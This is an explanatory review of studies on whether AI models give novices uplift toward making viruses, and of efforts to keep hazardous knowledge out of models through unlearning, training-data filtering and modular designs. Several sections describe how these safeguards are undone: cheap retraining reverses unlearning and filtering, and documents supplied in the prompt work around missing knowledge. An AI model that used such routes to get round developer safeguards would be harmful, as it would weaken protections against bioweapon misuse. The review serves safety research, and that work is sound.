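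Participants could attend 39 sessions of four hours each. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The internet group could use search engines, scientific papers and videos, and could read online forums but not post on them. Software blocked chatbots and AI-written search summaries. Neither group could message outsiders for help.

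The five tasks simulated the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus and measure an amount of RNA. All the materials were harmless, and the researchers kept the tasks separate so that none used the results of another. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, so they had to work out how to use the equipment and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

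The people who judged the samples did not know which group each one came from. Hong and colleagues registered in advance that they would mainly compare the share of each group that completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. After the sessions ended, but before they knew who was in which group, they lowered one pass mark, cutting the amount of virus required to a fifth of the original figure, because they had given participants too little material to reach that figure.

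| Task | Internet only (76 people) | With AI models (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Producing a virus | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% |
| All three central tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

In the main comparison, four people with AI models and five people without them succeeded. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences across all 153 participants was statistically significant. The rates for four of the individual tasks can be calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.

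Growing cells was the task where the AI group's advantage came closest to statistical significance. If AI help made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would still appear by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual cut-off of 5%. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the other group, and the probability of a gap that large arising by chance fell to 2.5%. This second result calls for caution because people decided whether to keep attending after they were randomly assigned, so the regular attenders in the two groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes a chance finding more likely.

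Because so few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. It accounts for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. The model estimates that AI help multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI help may have reduced the chance of success. The estimated probability that it helped at all is 85.5%.

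The AI group also tended to get further on tasks that people did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for every step except the last step of assembling DNA. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people appear at every step and nobody can reach a late step without passing the earlier ones. In a second statistical model, the probability that AI help moved people further along was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

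That partial progress could matter for misuse, because an attacker who gets further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen. But the trial ended after eight weeks, so nobody knows whether the AI group would have pulled ahead or both groups would have got stuck at the same difficult steps.

### Why the trial could have missed a real effect

Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to succeed. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters, whom they surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%. There were only nine successes in total, so chance had a large influence on the result.

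The researchers calculated that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI help doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The chance was 73% if AI help tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%. By a standard formula, detecting the smaller increase nine times in ten would take well over 400 people in each group, nearly six times as many as took part, and each person would need eight weeks in a laboratory.

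The trial therefore makes a gain of 20 percentage points very unlikely, but AI help could still have doubled a low success rate. News reports that the trial found "no significant difference" do not mean that AI help had no effect.

The study's two senior authors interpret the low success rates differently. Joe Torres said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the findings should temper concern about people with no scientific background. Luca Righetti said that the success of any novices in making a virus should not be dismissed. Both views are reasonable. Righetti's point applies at least as much to the internet as to AI, since nine people produced the harmless virus without a chatbot. But all the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and the right materials, which an attacker would first have to obtain.

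### A ceiling on what filters could have prevented

The companies' safety classifiers were switched off for the trial, so it did not test how well they work, but it can put an upper bound on how much help they could have prevented. A restriction can only take away help that the unrestricted model would have given, so in the formula it can prevent at most s1 − s0, unless a jailbroken model leaves people worse off than having no model.

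On the central tasks, the AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the internet group's, with a 95% range from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. On the best estimate, even a perfect filter would have prevented no successes. At the top of the range, it would have prevented about seven for every 100 people who tried. That is small in absolute terms, but it is about equal to the internet group's whole success rate, so a filter could in principle have halved the number of successes in the AI group.

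This ceiling applies only to novices using mid-2025 models for laboratory work. The trial left out planning an attack, obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and models may help more with those. It also simplified the DNA task and did not require participants to combine the separate steps into one project. Real projects, with or without AI, would probably succeed less often than either group did.

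The comparison may also overstate how much uplift a restriction on hosted models could prevent. The internet group could not use any language model, whereas a real attacker could fall back on an open-weight one. A trial would need a third group with only open-weight models to measure how much difference that makes, and ideally a fourth with the restricted product as the public gets it.

The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial, and companies that made the models advised on it. Hong and colleagues report that funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it. Because the trial was registered in advance and the judging was blinded, it is unlikely that a funder biased the main result. Influence on the choice of tasks and time limit is harder to rule out.

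### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Some of the evidence fits the tacit-knowledge explanation for this result, that novices fail because text cannot teach laboratory skill. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells in a way that text can't. Over the eight weeks, belief that the models were helpful also fell among people who used them, while it rose among people who had no access to them.

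The cell results fit much less well. Growing cells requires keeping equipment sterile and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor. The researchers had therefore expected it to be hard, but more than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher.

Participants often had trouble with DNA assembly because the models gave them bad advice. The task required them to work with genetic sequences and choose matching materials, and the models frequently gave them wrong sequences and materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but got them right at about the same rate. Torres told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

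In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) went back through the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models often gave incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. In their example, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method of joining them, and a 2026 model gets both right.

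How long the trial's result will hold depends on why the novices failed. If they mainly lacked manual skill, better models would change little until they could teach it in some other way, such as by watching through a camera. If the main cause was wrong answers from the models, each improvement in accuracy could raise the novices' success rate. The DNA task supports the second explanation most clearly, and many people dropped out of the central sequence at that task.

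Participants may also have used the models badly. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. People who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more successful at growing cells. This is only weak evidence that more use would not have helped, because people who are struggling may also ask more questions. Four hours of training may not have taught participants what to ask, and novices often can't tell which answers need checking.

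### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, from the AI company Scale AI and SecureBio, tested knowledge and problem-solving without a laboratory. They recruited 10 people with mostly non-scientific backgrounds, such as English, film and psychology, and 47 people with technical backgrounds who could program. All were biology novices by their own account.

The ten answered six sets of written questions over two months, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. Each person's results could therefore be compared with their own, so differences in ability matter less. The 47 programmers worked on two sets of longer tasks that involved coding or designing a biological construct. Each typically did one task, either with models or without. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for many of the written questions to 13 hours for the longest design task.

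The AI group could use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. After adjusting for differences between people and questions, Zhang and colleagues estimate that AI help raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

The reported "4.16× more accurate" is an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. At 5% accuracy, the odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives about 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 18%, so novices with models were about 3.6 times as likely to be right. The two measures are close here only because accuracy started so low. Starting from 50%, the same odds ratio would raise accuracy to about 81%, which is less than double.

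The improvement was large on most of the eight sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI models. On a similar test about human pathogens, the scores were 10.4% and 41.3%. The largest gain was on a coding task, from 16.7% to 77.8%, but both groups scored zero on another coding task.

Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, including the virology test, where experts averaged 22.2%. On the fourth, molecular biology, experts scored 32.5% and novices 25.3%. But the novices had up to 90 minutes for each question, while the experts had 15 to 30. The experts also had no AI help, so the comparison does not show that a novice with a model would beat an expert with one.

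The small number of participants is a more serious limitation. Ten people produced the results on the six written sets, and usually only two of them worked on any one question. Most of those ten were staff paid by the hour. The participants were new to biology, but some had experience testing language models or writing prompts and were perhaps better than most novices at getting answers out of a chatbot. The range around the odds ratio, from 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect, but it is less clear that ten other people would show the same effect.

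### When the novice makes the model worse

On most question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had the figures, the best model alone outscored novices who had help from several models. On molecular biology, a model alone scored 49.2%, while assisted novices scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical research questions, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%.

A novice using a model can score lower than the model would alone by describing the problem badly or rejecting a correct answer. Most participants in the AI group tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed doubt about which model to believe. One got contradictory answers from Claude and Gemini and had to do more research to choose between them. Checking is usually sensible, but someone who knows less than the model will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues found that participants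 who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

Deferring to the models would have worked less well in Active Site's laboratory, where they often gave wrong advice about DNA. Novices do best when they trust a model's correct advice and check the rest, but they usually can't tell which advice is correct.

Assisted novices did beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions that is not limited to biology, scoring 27.8% compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is most useful on open-ended questions. That may be right, but some of these questions were available in full online and a few participants came across them, so the researchers stopped collecting data on this set early.

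AI help made no clear difference on one long virology design task. Novices without models scored 58.2% and those with models scored 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups a scientific paper that explained the central method, so participants had to interpret a source instead of finding one. If that explains the result, much of the benefit elsewhere may have come from help with finding and selecting the right information. This would fit the earlier argument that public information can still be out of a beginner's reach. But the evidence is thin, because only about 15 people did the task and the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions for one part.

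### What the 89.6% figure measures

Zhang and colleagues state in their summary that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. The study does not show that nine in ten novices can get past the safeguards, though news reports and other papers may describe the result that way.

According to the body of the paper, 89.6% gave "no indication of difficulty overcoming safeguards". After each task, participants wrote at least a paragraph about how it had gone. The suggested questions covered where they had got stuck and when a model had been unhelpful, misleading or frustrating, but not safeguards. A language model then read the notes and marked 10.4% as describing struggles with refusals or safety filters. The remaining 89.6% became the headline figure.

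That remainder includes people who were never refused, people who were refused and did not mention it, and people who got past a refusal easily. Only the last group would be evidence that novices can defeat safeguards, and the figure does not count that group separately.

It is also unclear what the percentage counts. The figures for participants with models all match whole numbers out of 77, but only 57 people took part in the study, so the unit may be one person's notes on one set of tasks instead of one person. The paper also reports "LLM refusal" for 24.7% of cases with AI models and 22.1% of cases without them, so that label can't simply count refusals that participants received.

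The content of the questions matters more than these details. Most were test items about biology and laboratory work, and the virology test was designed to exclude explicitly hazardous material. A good filter would allow many of these questions, because students and researchers ask similar ones every day. The absence of complaints could therefore mean that the safeguards were correctly allowing ordinary biology, and the figure might even reassure someone worried about the burden on legitimate science.

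The safeguards were active, though. When Zhang and colleagues ran four models alone on the long virology design task, two of them refused most or all of the prompts. This was also the only task on which novices with AI help did no better than those without it. Refusals may have contributed to that, although both groups had the paper and the sample was small. If so, the safeguards worked roughly as their developers would want, with some effect on the most sensitive task and little on the rest.

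Zhang and colleagues go further and conclude that current safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use. To support this, they would need to ask novices to seek material that the filters are meant to block, record every refusal, and check whether the people who got through received useful answers. The 89.6% figure does not estimate b, the chance of getting past a restriction.

They also suggest that plausible but wrong answers might deter misuse better than refusals, because users who are refused know to look elsewhere. They did not compare the two. Active Site's trial shows that wrong answers can waste a novice's time, but its participants were asking harmless questions. A developer who deliberately gave false answers would also mislead researchers flagged by mistake, who might act on them.

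### Why the two results differ

Participants in the two studies used many of the same models, so differences in the models' ability can't explain much of the gap. Laboratory work, unlike a test, requires manual skill as well as knowledge, but this alone does not explain why AI help *multiplied* success so much more on the tests.

Suppose a novice needs both the right knowledge and the skill to apply it. In this invented example, one novice in ten has the skill, 20% find the knowledge using the internet, and 70% find it using a model. The model then raises the success rate from 2% to 7%, a factor of 3.5, even though lack of skill keeps both rates low. If the factor were only 1.4, the model would have to be adding less knowledge in the laboratory than it does on a test.

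AI help would be expected to make more difference on written questions than in the laboratory. The virology test's questions are meant to be hard to look up, while a novice can find videos of many standard laboratory techniques. Active Site's participants also had eight weeks and could learn from failed attempts, which gave the internet group time to catch up. People answering the written questions often had 90 minutes and nobody to tell them whether they were right. The models also often gave wrong answers on the DNA task, where laboratory participants most needed an exact one.

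Chance may explain some of the remaining difference. Zhang and colleagues' 95% range, converted from odds into a ratio of success rates, is about 2.4 to 5.3, which slightly overlaps Active Site's pooled range of 0.74 to 2.62. The true effects probably differ, but perhaps by less than the headline figures.

The laboratory trial deserves more weight in estimating whether a novice could make a weapon, because it tested whether people could make things. The computer study is more relevant to work that produces a document or design, such as choosing a method or planning an experiment. A restriction that removed AI help in mid-2025 would probably have set novices back considerably on that kind of work, and much less in laboratory work.

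### Newer models and more skilled users

Both studies are old by AI standards. A limited search of news coverage found no published trial of novices using 2026 models, but Active Site has scheduled a follow-up for later in 2026. According to Hindustan Times, four leading models with better biological capabilities came out in the six months it took to publish the first trial. Torres said these models seemed less likely to invent plausible but wrong genetic sequences.

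This, together with the improvement that Rodriguez and colleagues illustrate, is a good reason not to apply the 2025 ceiling to current models, but it is not yet evidence that novices would succeed more often. Even if a model gives the right advice when a researcher replays an old question, a novice may fail to ask that question or to carry out the answer. The follow-up trial should help settle whether novices do better, though developers will probably have released better models by the time its results appear.

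Neither study tested trained biologists, whom several experts quoted earlier considered the greater concern. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London policy institute, told Hindustan Times that people with advanced degrees in biology might gain more from AI than novices do. Anthropic's tests partly support this. People with doctorates worked much faster and wrote better protocols for complex virology experiments with its Mythos and Opus models than with only the internet, but every protocol still contained errors that would have made the experiment fail. Torres said the field lacks good data on who gains most from AI, experienced biologists or people who are unusually good at using models.

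Some of the missing evidence may never come from an open experiment. Published trials have used harmless stand-ins, and real pathogens may behave differently. No published study has tested whether AI helps people sustain production long enough to make a weapon on a large scale. Testing this by making parts of a biological weapon would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons.

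## Experiments in keeping the knowledge out of the model

Refusal training and filters leave dangerous knowledge in the model, so researchers have also tried removing it from finished models or leaving it out of the training text. Removal has mostly failed. Leaving it out has worked much better in small models, but a model trained this way can still use a document it is given, and anyone who has its parameters can train it on the missing material.

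### Unlearning and its reversal

Unlearning avoids the high cost of retraining a large model from scratch. The developer assembles two collections of text, one on the subject the model should forget and one on subjects it should keep. Further training then scrambles the model's internal activity on the first collection while holding it steady on the second. RMU, a widely used method introduced with the WMDP test of hazardous knowledge, pushes activity on the first collection towards a random pattern. Circuit breaking, a related method, turns that activity in a direction unrelated to its original one.

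Models treated this way do badly on questions about the forgotten subject, but the knowledge often returns. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier work and found that several hundred steps of further training (small updates to the model's parameters), or fewer, consistently undid such safeguards. It quotes an explanation from Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that later training usually puts a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves them intact. More training can remove the wrapper. In O'Brien and colleagues' own tests, circuit breaking soon stopped working even when the further training used harmless text unrelated to biology. A company that adapted such a model for its own business could therefore remove the safeguard by accident.

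Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, saw a similar pattern with medical knowledge. Right after unlearning, the model treated with RMU predicted medical text much worse than models trained on filtered text. During retraining, however, it caught up with an untreated model sooner than the filtered models did, so a poor score right after unlearning is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

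### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered the training text

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, instead filtered the training data in two stages. For the first stage, a language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. Software then searched every training document for these terms and kept those with fewer than two, about 92% of the total. This stage required very little computation.

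A small language model then classified the flagged documents as threat-related or ordinary biology. The researchers had trained it on 198,184 examples, including some labelled by experts. The whole filter used less than 1% of the computing used to train the models.

In practice, the researchers relied mostly on the list of terms. For both of their principal filtered models, they removed every flagged document from the main phase of training, or 8.42% of the total. The two models differed only in a shorter final phase that used more specialised text. For one, the researchers again removed every flagged document, about 9% of the documents in that phase. For the other, they kept the flagged documents that the second stage judged harmless and removed about 5%.

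The researchers trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They stopped once the models could score 50% on the public WMDP biosecurity test, where guessing scores 25%. They acknowledge that other open models of similar size are more capable.

WMDP is a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, with questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. It is also easy to game, since a program that always picks the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore made two stricter versions. One kept only the 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone. The other had 1,076 questions, and the model being tested rated each possible answer without seeing the others.

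The filtered models did no better than chance when they rated each answer separately. On the stricter multiple-choice test, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but somewhat higher than models with circuit breaking. The researchers saw no decline in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. But they tested harmless biology only at high-school and college level, and left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with the material they were removing. Their finding that filtering preserved general ability therefore does not extend to a virologist's work.

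### Retraining the filtered models

Filtering and circuit breaking performed about equally well against attacks that used only prompts. Filtering did better when the researchers tampered with the models by retraining each one on threat-related scientific text. This retraining ran for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, longer than any attack they found in comparable work. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as earlier safeguards added after training. Harmless retraining did not restore any of the missing knowledge.

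The 10,000 steps are less of a barrier to a determined person. The attack used about one token for every 1,800 in the model's original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that repeating the attack would cost less than $100 in computing, if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at very little extra cost.

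They think the text would be harder to get than the computing power. The WMDP team spent over $200,000 on its documents and test questions, and truly dangerous material might take more expertise to assemble. But an attacker wouldn't need the test questions, and nobody has measured how good the text has to be. The argument is plausible for a novice, who would have to recognise the right papers before training a model on them, but much less convincing for a trained biologist.

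The researchers also tried replacing the filtered information with false information. They had another model rewrite the threat-related documents with errors and added the results to the training text. This gave no clear benefit over filtering, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better on the test. This result weakens Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that wrong answers might deter misuse better than refusals, at least when developers try to produce wrong answers this way.

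### Documents supplied in the prompt

A model can answer questions from a text in its prompt without having learned the subject. To see how much this weakens filtering, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the summaries of biology papers. They gave models each question either alone ("closed-book") or with the summary that contained the answer ("open-book"). The filtered models did well on the open-book version.

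Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the summary, so the two safeguards complement each other. But none of the combinations worked when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the text.

Many chatbots can search the web, so a user might not have to find the document themselves. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find harmful information, a person could use the tool directly, so the model may add little. Google made a similar argument about its chatbot's answers. The argument has the same weakness here, because a filtered model with a search tool might still help a beginner choose among sources and combine them.

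How well it would do so is unknown. Each open-book question came with one short text that contained the answer. Finding it there is much easier than reconciling several papers or working out why an experiment failed, and a model that had never studied virology might be poor at those harder tasks. Rathi and Radford worry that larger models could learn what they need from a few examples that a search tool supplies. They add that such a model would have to reason at length about an unfamiliar subject, which would give safety classifiers more text to inspect. That would help only if the company hosts the model rather than releasing it for download.

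In the earlier formula, q is the share of a model's usefulness that remains after a jailbreak. Leaving knowledge out of a hosted model lowers q, but giving the model a search tool raises it again. Kyle O'Brien, one of the two lead researchers on *Deep Ignorance*, wrote on the forum LessWrong that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, because attackers can retrain them or supply the information. He worries that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution.

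### What the companies have reported

Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) in the same month as *Deep Ignorance*. The paper compared pairs of models trained from scratch, one on ordinary text and one on text without documents that a classifier had scored as harmful. The classifier looked for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on tests of general knowledge, science, prose or code.

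The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above the 25% expected from guessing, and the filter removed 2.9 of those points, which Anthropic describes as a 33% reduction. The unfiltered model had so little knowledge of the subject that the test could not show a large loss. Chen and colleagues did not examine whether retraining or clever prompting would bring the knowledge back.

They also found that a filter can do well on labelled examples and still fail in use. On test documents written by AI models, their most accurate classifier was a large Claude model following written instructions. But when they added it as a second check on real training text, the resulting model scored slightly higher on hazardous knowledge than one trained without filtering. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A developer may therefore have to train a model, which is slow and expensive,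 to find out whether a filter works.

Outsiders know little about how companies filter the training data for their main products. OpenAI wrote in its documentation for an open-weight model that it had filtered the training data "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies "are incredibly secretive" about such things. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed public statements from several developers and found that no developer explained precisely what it had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result.

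### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard each text whole, even when a news story about drought contains one sentence on disease or a paper on disease is mostly statistics. Rathi, at Anthropic, and Radford, an independent researcher, tried removing only the tokens related to the unwanted subject. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. Their models were too small to show any real ability to help with weapons.

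Researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters to compare two versions of token filtering with document filtering. In one version, the model could read the medical words but did not learn to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced the words. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less damage to the models' ability in biology than document filtering did.

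Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. With the blank marker, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, slightly lower than the unfiltered model on biology, and no worse on other subjects.

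The factor of 7,000 measures how much knowledge the model lacked before anyone tampered with it. Filtering had a smaller effect on the amount of retraining needed to restore that knowledge. Reversing the blank-marker version took 13 times as many tokens as reversing RMU. As models grew, filtering removed more knowledge, but restoring it took less retraining relative to the computing used to train them originally.

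Rathi and Radford found that token filtering with the blank marker made it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions, though some researchers had feared that ignorance of a dangerous subject would make such training harder. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents had trouble telling the two kinds of request apart and refused ordinary ones almost as often as medical ones. They think refusal is easier to learn when the model only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones.

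When the researchers deliberately mislabelled some of the text, even a small rise in the filter's error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything that looks faintly medical, and a large enough model can relearn most of the harmless material from what is left. But the more aggressive filters lowered performance on everything.

### Suppressing the subject during training

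Filtering only withholds information about a subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also trained the model to do badly at it. They removed the most medical documents from the training text, up to a fifth of all tokens. At every fiftieth step of ordinary training, they inserted one step that trained the model in reverse on some of the removed documents, making it worse at predicting them.

They then retrained each model on medical text and counted how many tokens it needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results in millions of tokens.

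| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering alone | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, suppression increased the amount of retraining needed by a factor of just over 20. Adding RMU after training helped much less, and its benefit hardly changed with model size. Suppression harmed the model's biology performance somewhat more than document filtering alone did, and barely affected general text prediction.

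The starting point was very low, however. Glarou and Jaggi point out that the 2.09 million tokens amount to about 0.01% of the model's original training data. Every model they tested caught up with the unfiltered one. On medical exam questions, suppression's advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of a longer attack. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once, so some of the jump between the second-largest and largest sizes could be chance.

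Document filtering alone failed after about 100,000 tokens in this study, but in *Deep Ignorance* it held up for hundreds of millions. Glarou and Jaggi measured recovery by when a model could predict medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues measured it by whether the model could answer test questions. A model may pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it learns enough facts to pass a test, in which case text prediction would make safeguards look weaker than they are. A few hundred test questions may also miss knowledge that has returned, which would make safeguards look stronger than they are. Neither measure shows when a model becomes useful to an attacker.

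### Models of DNA and proteins

Scientists use AI models trained on biological sequences to predict the effects of mutations or design new proteins. Developers usually release these models openly, so leaving out training data has been the main safeguard. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers of Evo 2, which learns from DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. The omission made ESM3-open much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and changed little else.

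A team from Scale AI, two universities and two safety organisations built BioRiskEval, a set of tests of how well such gaps in a model's knowledge hold up. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson report that less than an hour of further training on one high-end chip largely closed the gap in a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. The model could then predict sequences from an excluded group of viruses about as well as harmless sequences from its original training.

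Wei and colleagues also found signs that Evo 2 had kept some of the ability despite the filtering. Without any retraining, its internal activity could predict the effects of viral mutations about as well as ESM-2, a protein model trained on unfiltered data. Both predicted poorly, with a correlation of only about 0.2 between prediction and measurement, where 1 would be perfect. The researchers consider that far too low for reliable misuse. ESM-2 is also a different kind of model, so the comparison doesn't rule out that an unfiltered Evo 2 would have been much better.

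Maiwald and colleagues, whose team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and SecureBio, dealt with this problem by training filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model. They used the ESM-2 design in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The narrowest filter removed only the proteins of human-infecting viruses, while the broadest removed all viral proteins and anything closely resembling them.

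Before anyone tampered with the models, filtering worked as intended. From the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, the correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements of viral mutations rose by 0.196, compared with only 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. On non-viral proteins, the two groups gained almost exactly the same amount. The effect on viral proteins was uneven, and most of the loss was in one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models had predicted best. For most other families, the researchers could not be confident that filtering had reduced the ability to predict mutations at all.

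Retraining on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. The computing cost rose with model size, from about $15 for a model roughly a fifth the size of the largest to between $47 and $79 for the largest, so it could become a real obstacle for much bigger models. The estimate leaves out the work of finding the sequences. Maiwald and colleagues think this omission is reasonable because most of the sequences are public.

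An attacker may not need the excluded data to recover some of the ability. When the researchers gave the largest filtered model extra training on measurements of non-viral proteins, its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model. The same training closed 33% of the gap on a separate set of viral tests chosen to be unlike the training data. An unfiltered model given the same extra training still performed better, so the permitted data restored only part of the ability the filter had removed.

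When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some groups of viruses from the training data, the models got worse mainly at those groups. The models had not worked out the missing groups from the ones that remained, so data that nobody can download would be hard to replace. This supports the call by Jassi Pannu and other researchers to limit access to some new pathogen data. Such limits would not affect sequences that are already public, and they would require the laboratories that produce new ones to agree on which to withhold.

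### What small models cannot settle

The largest model in any of these experiments had about 7 billion parameters, and the language models tested were too weak to guide anyone through laboratory work. Researchers therefore measured quiz scores and text prediction on stand-ins for weapons knowledge, such as medicine or the WMDP questions. None of the studies gave a filtered model to novices to test whether filtering reduced uplift.

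Most of the studies found that filtering had a bigger effect in larger models, but this trend may not continue. A more capable model might learn a lot from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses, or work out a missing fact from ordinary biology. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that filtering becomes more effective as models grow to a certain size, then less effective beyond it.

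A model can learn a lot about a topic from related material. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) reports a small experiment with a model trained on children's stories, none of them about deadlines. The model still predicted stories about deadlines as well as an ordinary model did 65% of the way through its training, presumably because most of what happens in those stories also happens in others. Virology shares less with the rest of biology than deadline stories share with other stories, but a developer would need to know how much less.

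### Ignorance and the vetted researcher

A developer can lift a model's refusals for scientists it trusts, but a model without advanced virology knowledge can't help anyone with that subject, including people who develop vaccines. The developer could train two models, one with the knowledge and one without, but Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the cost of doing so for a leading model prohibitive.

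Rathi and Radford suggest a cheaper option, in which a company trains a filtered model for the public and then teaches a copy the missing material for trusted users. Their results indicate that a model regains most of the missing ability early in this training, so the company would not need to train a second model from scratch. It would still have to run two models, one of which might have few users. O'Brien and colleagues propose another cheaper option, which uses the open-book weakness. The company would keep a private library of restricted documents and let the model consult it only for trusted users. This needs only one model, but its answers might be worse than those of a model trained on the material.

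Roland and colleagues, most of them at the company AE Studio, worked with Anthropic on a third approach, called GRAM. They added small sections to a model, one for each sensitive subject. Training on a virology paper always updates the virology section, but updates the rest of the model only some of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge should then collect in that section, which the developer can switch off for the public and leave on for a vetted laboratory. With four subjects, a single training run gives 16 possible combinations of sections switched on or off.

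They tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language in a model of 800 million parameters. Switching off a section removed the subject about as thoroughly as filtering would have, with little effect on anything else. The model also resisted a small amount of retraining, about half a million tokens, roughly as well as a filtered one did. Producing five versions took a fifth as much compute as training five filtered models, and the method worked about as well as filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

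If the method worked at full scale, it would close a gap in trusted-access schemes like Anthropic's, in which the public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 share one model. Jailbreaking a public version without the virology section would expose much less. The remaining ways to get virology help from AI would be to use a vetted account, give the public model a document containing the missing knowledge, or use a different model.

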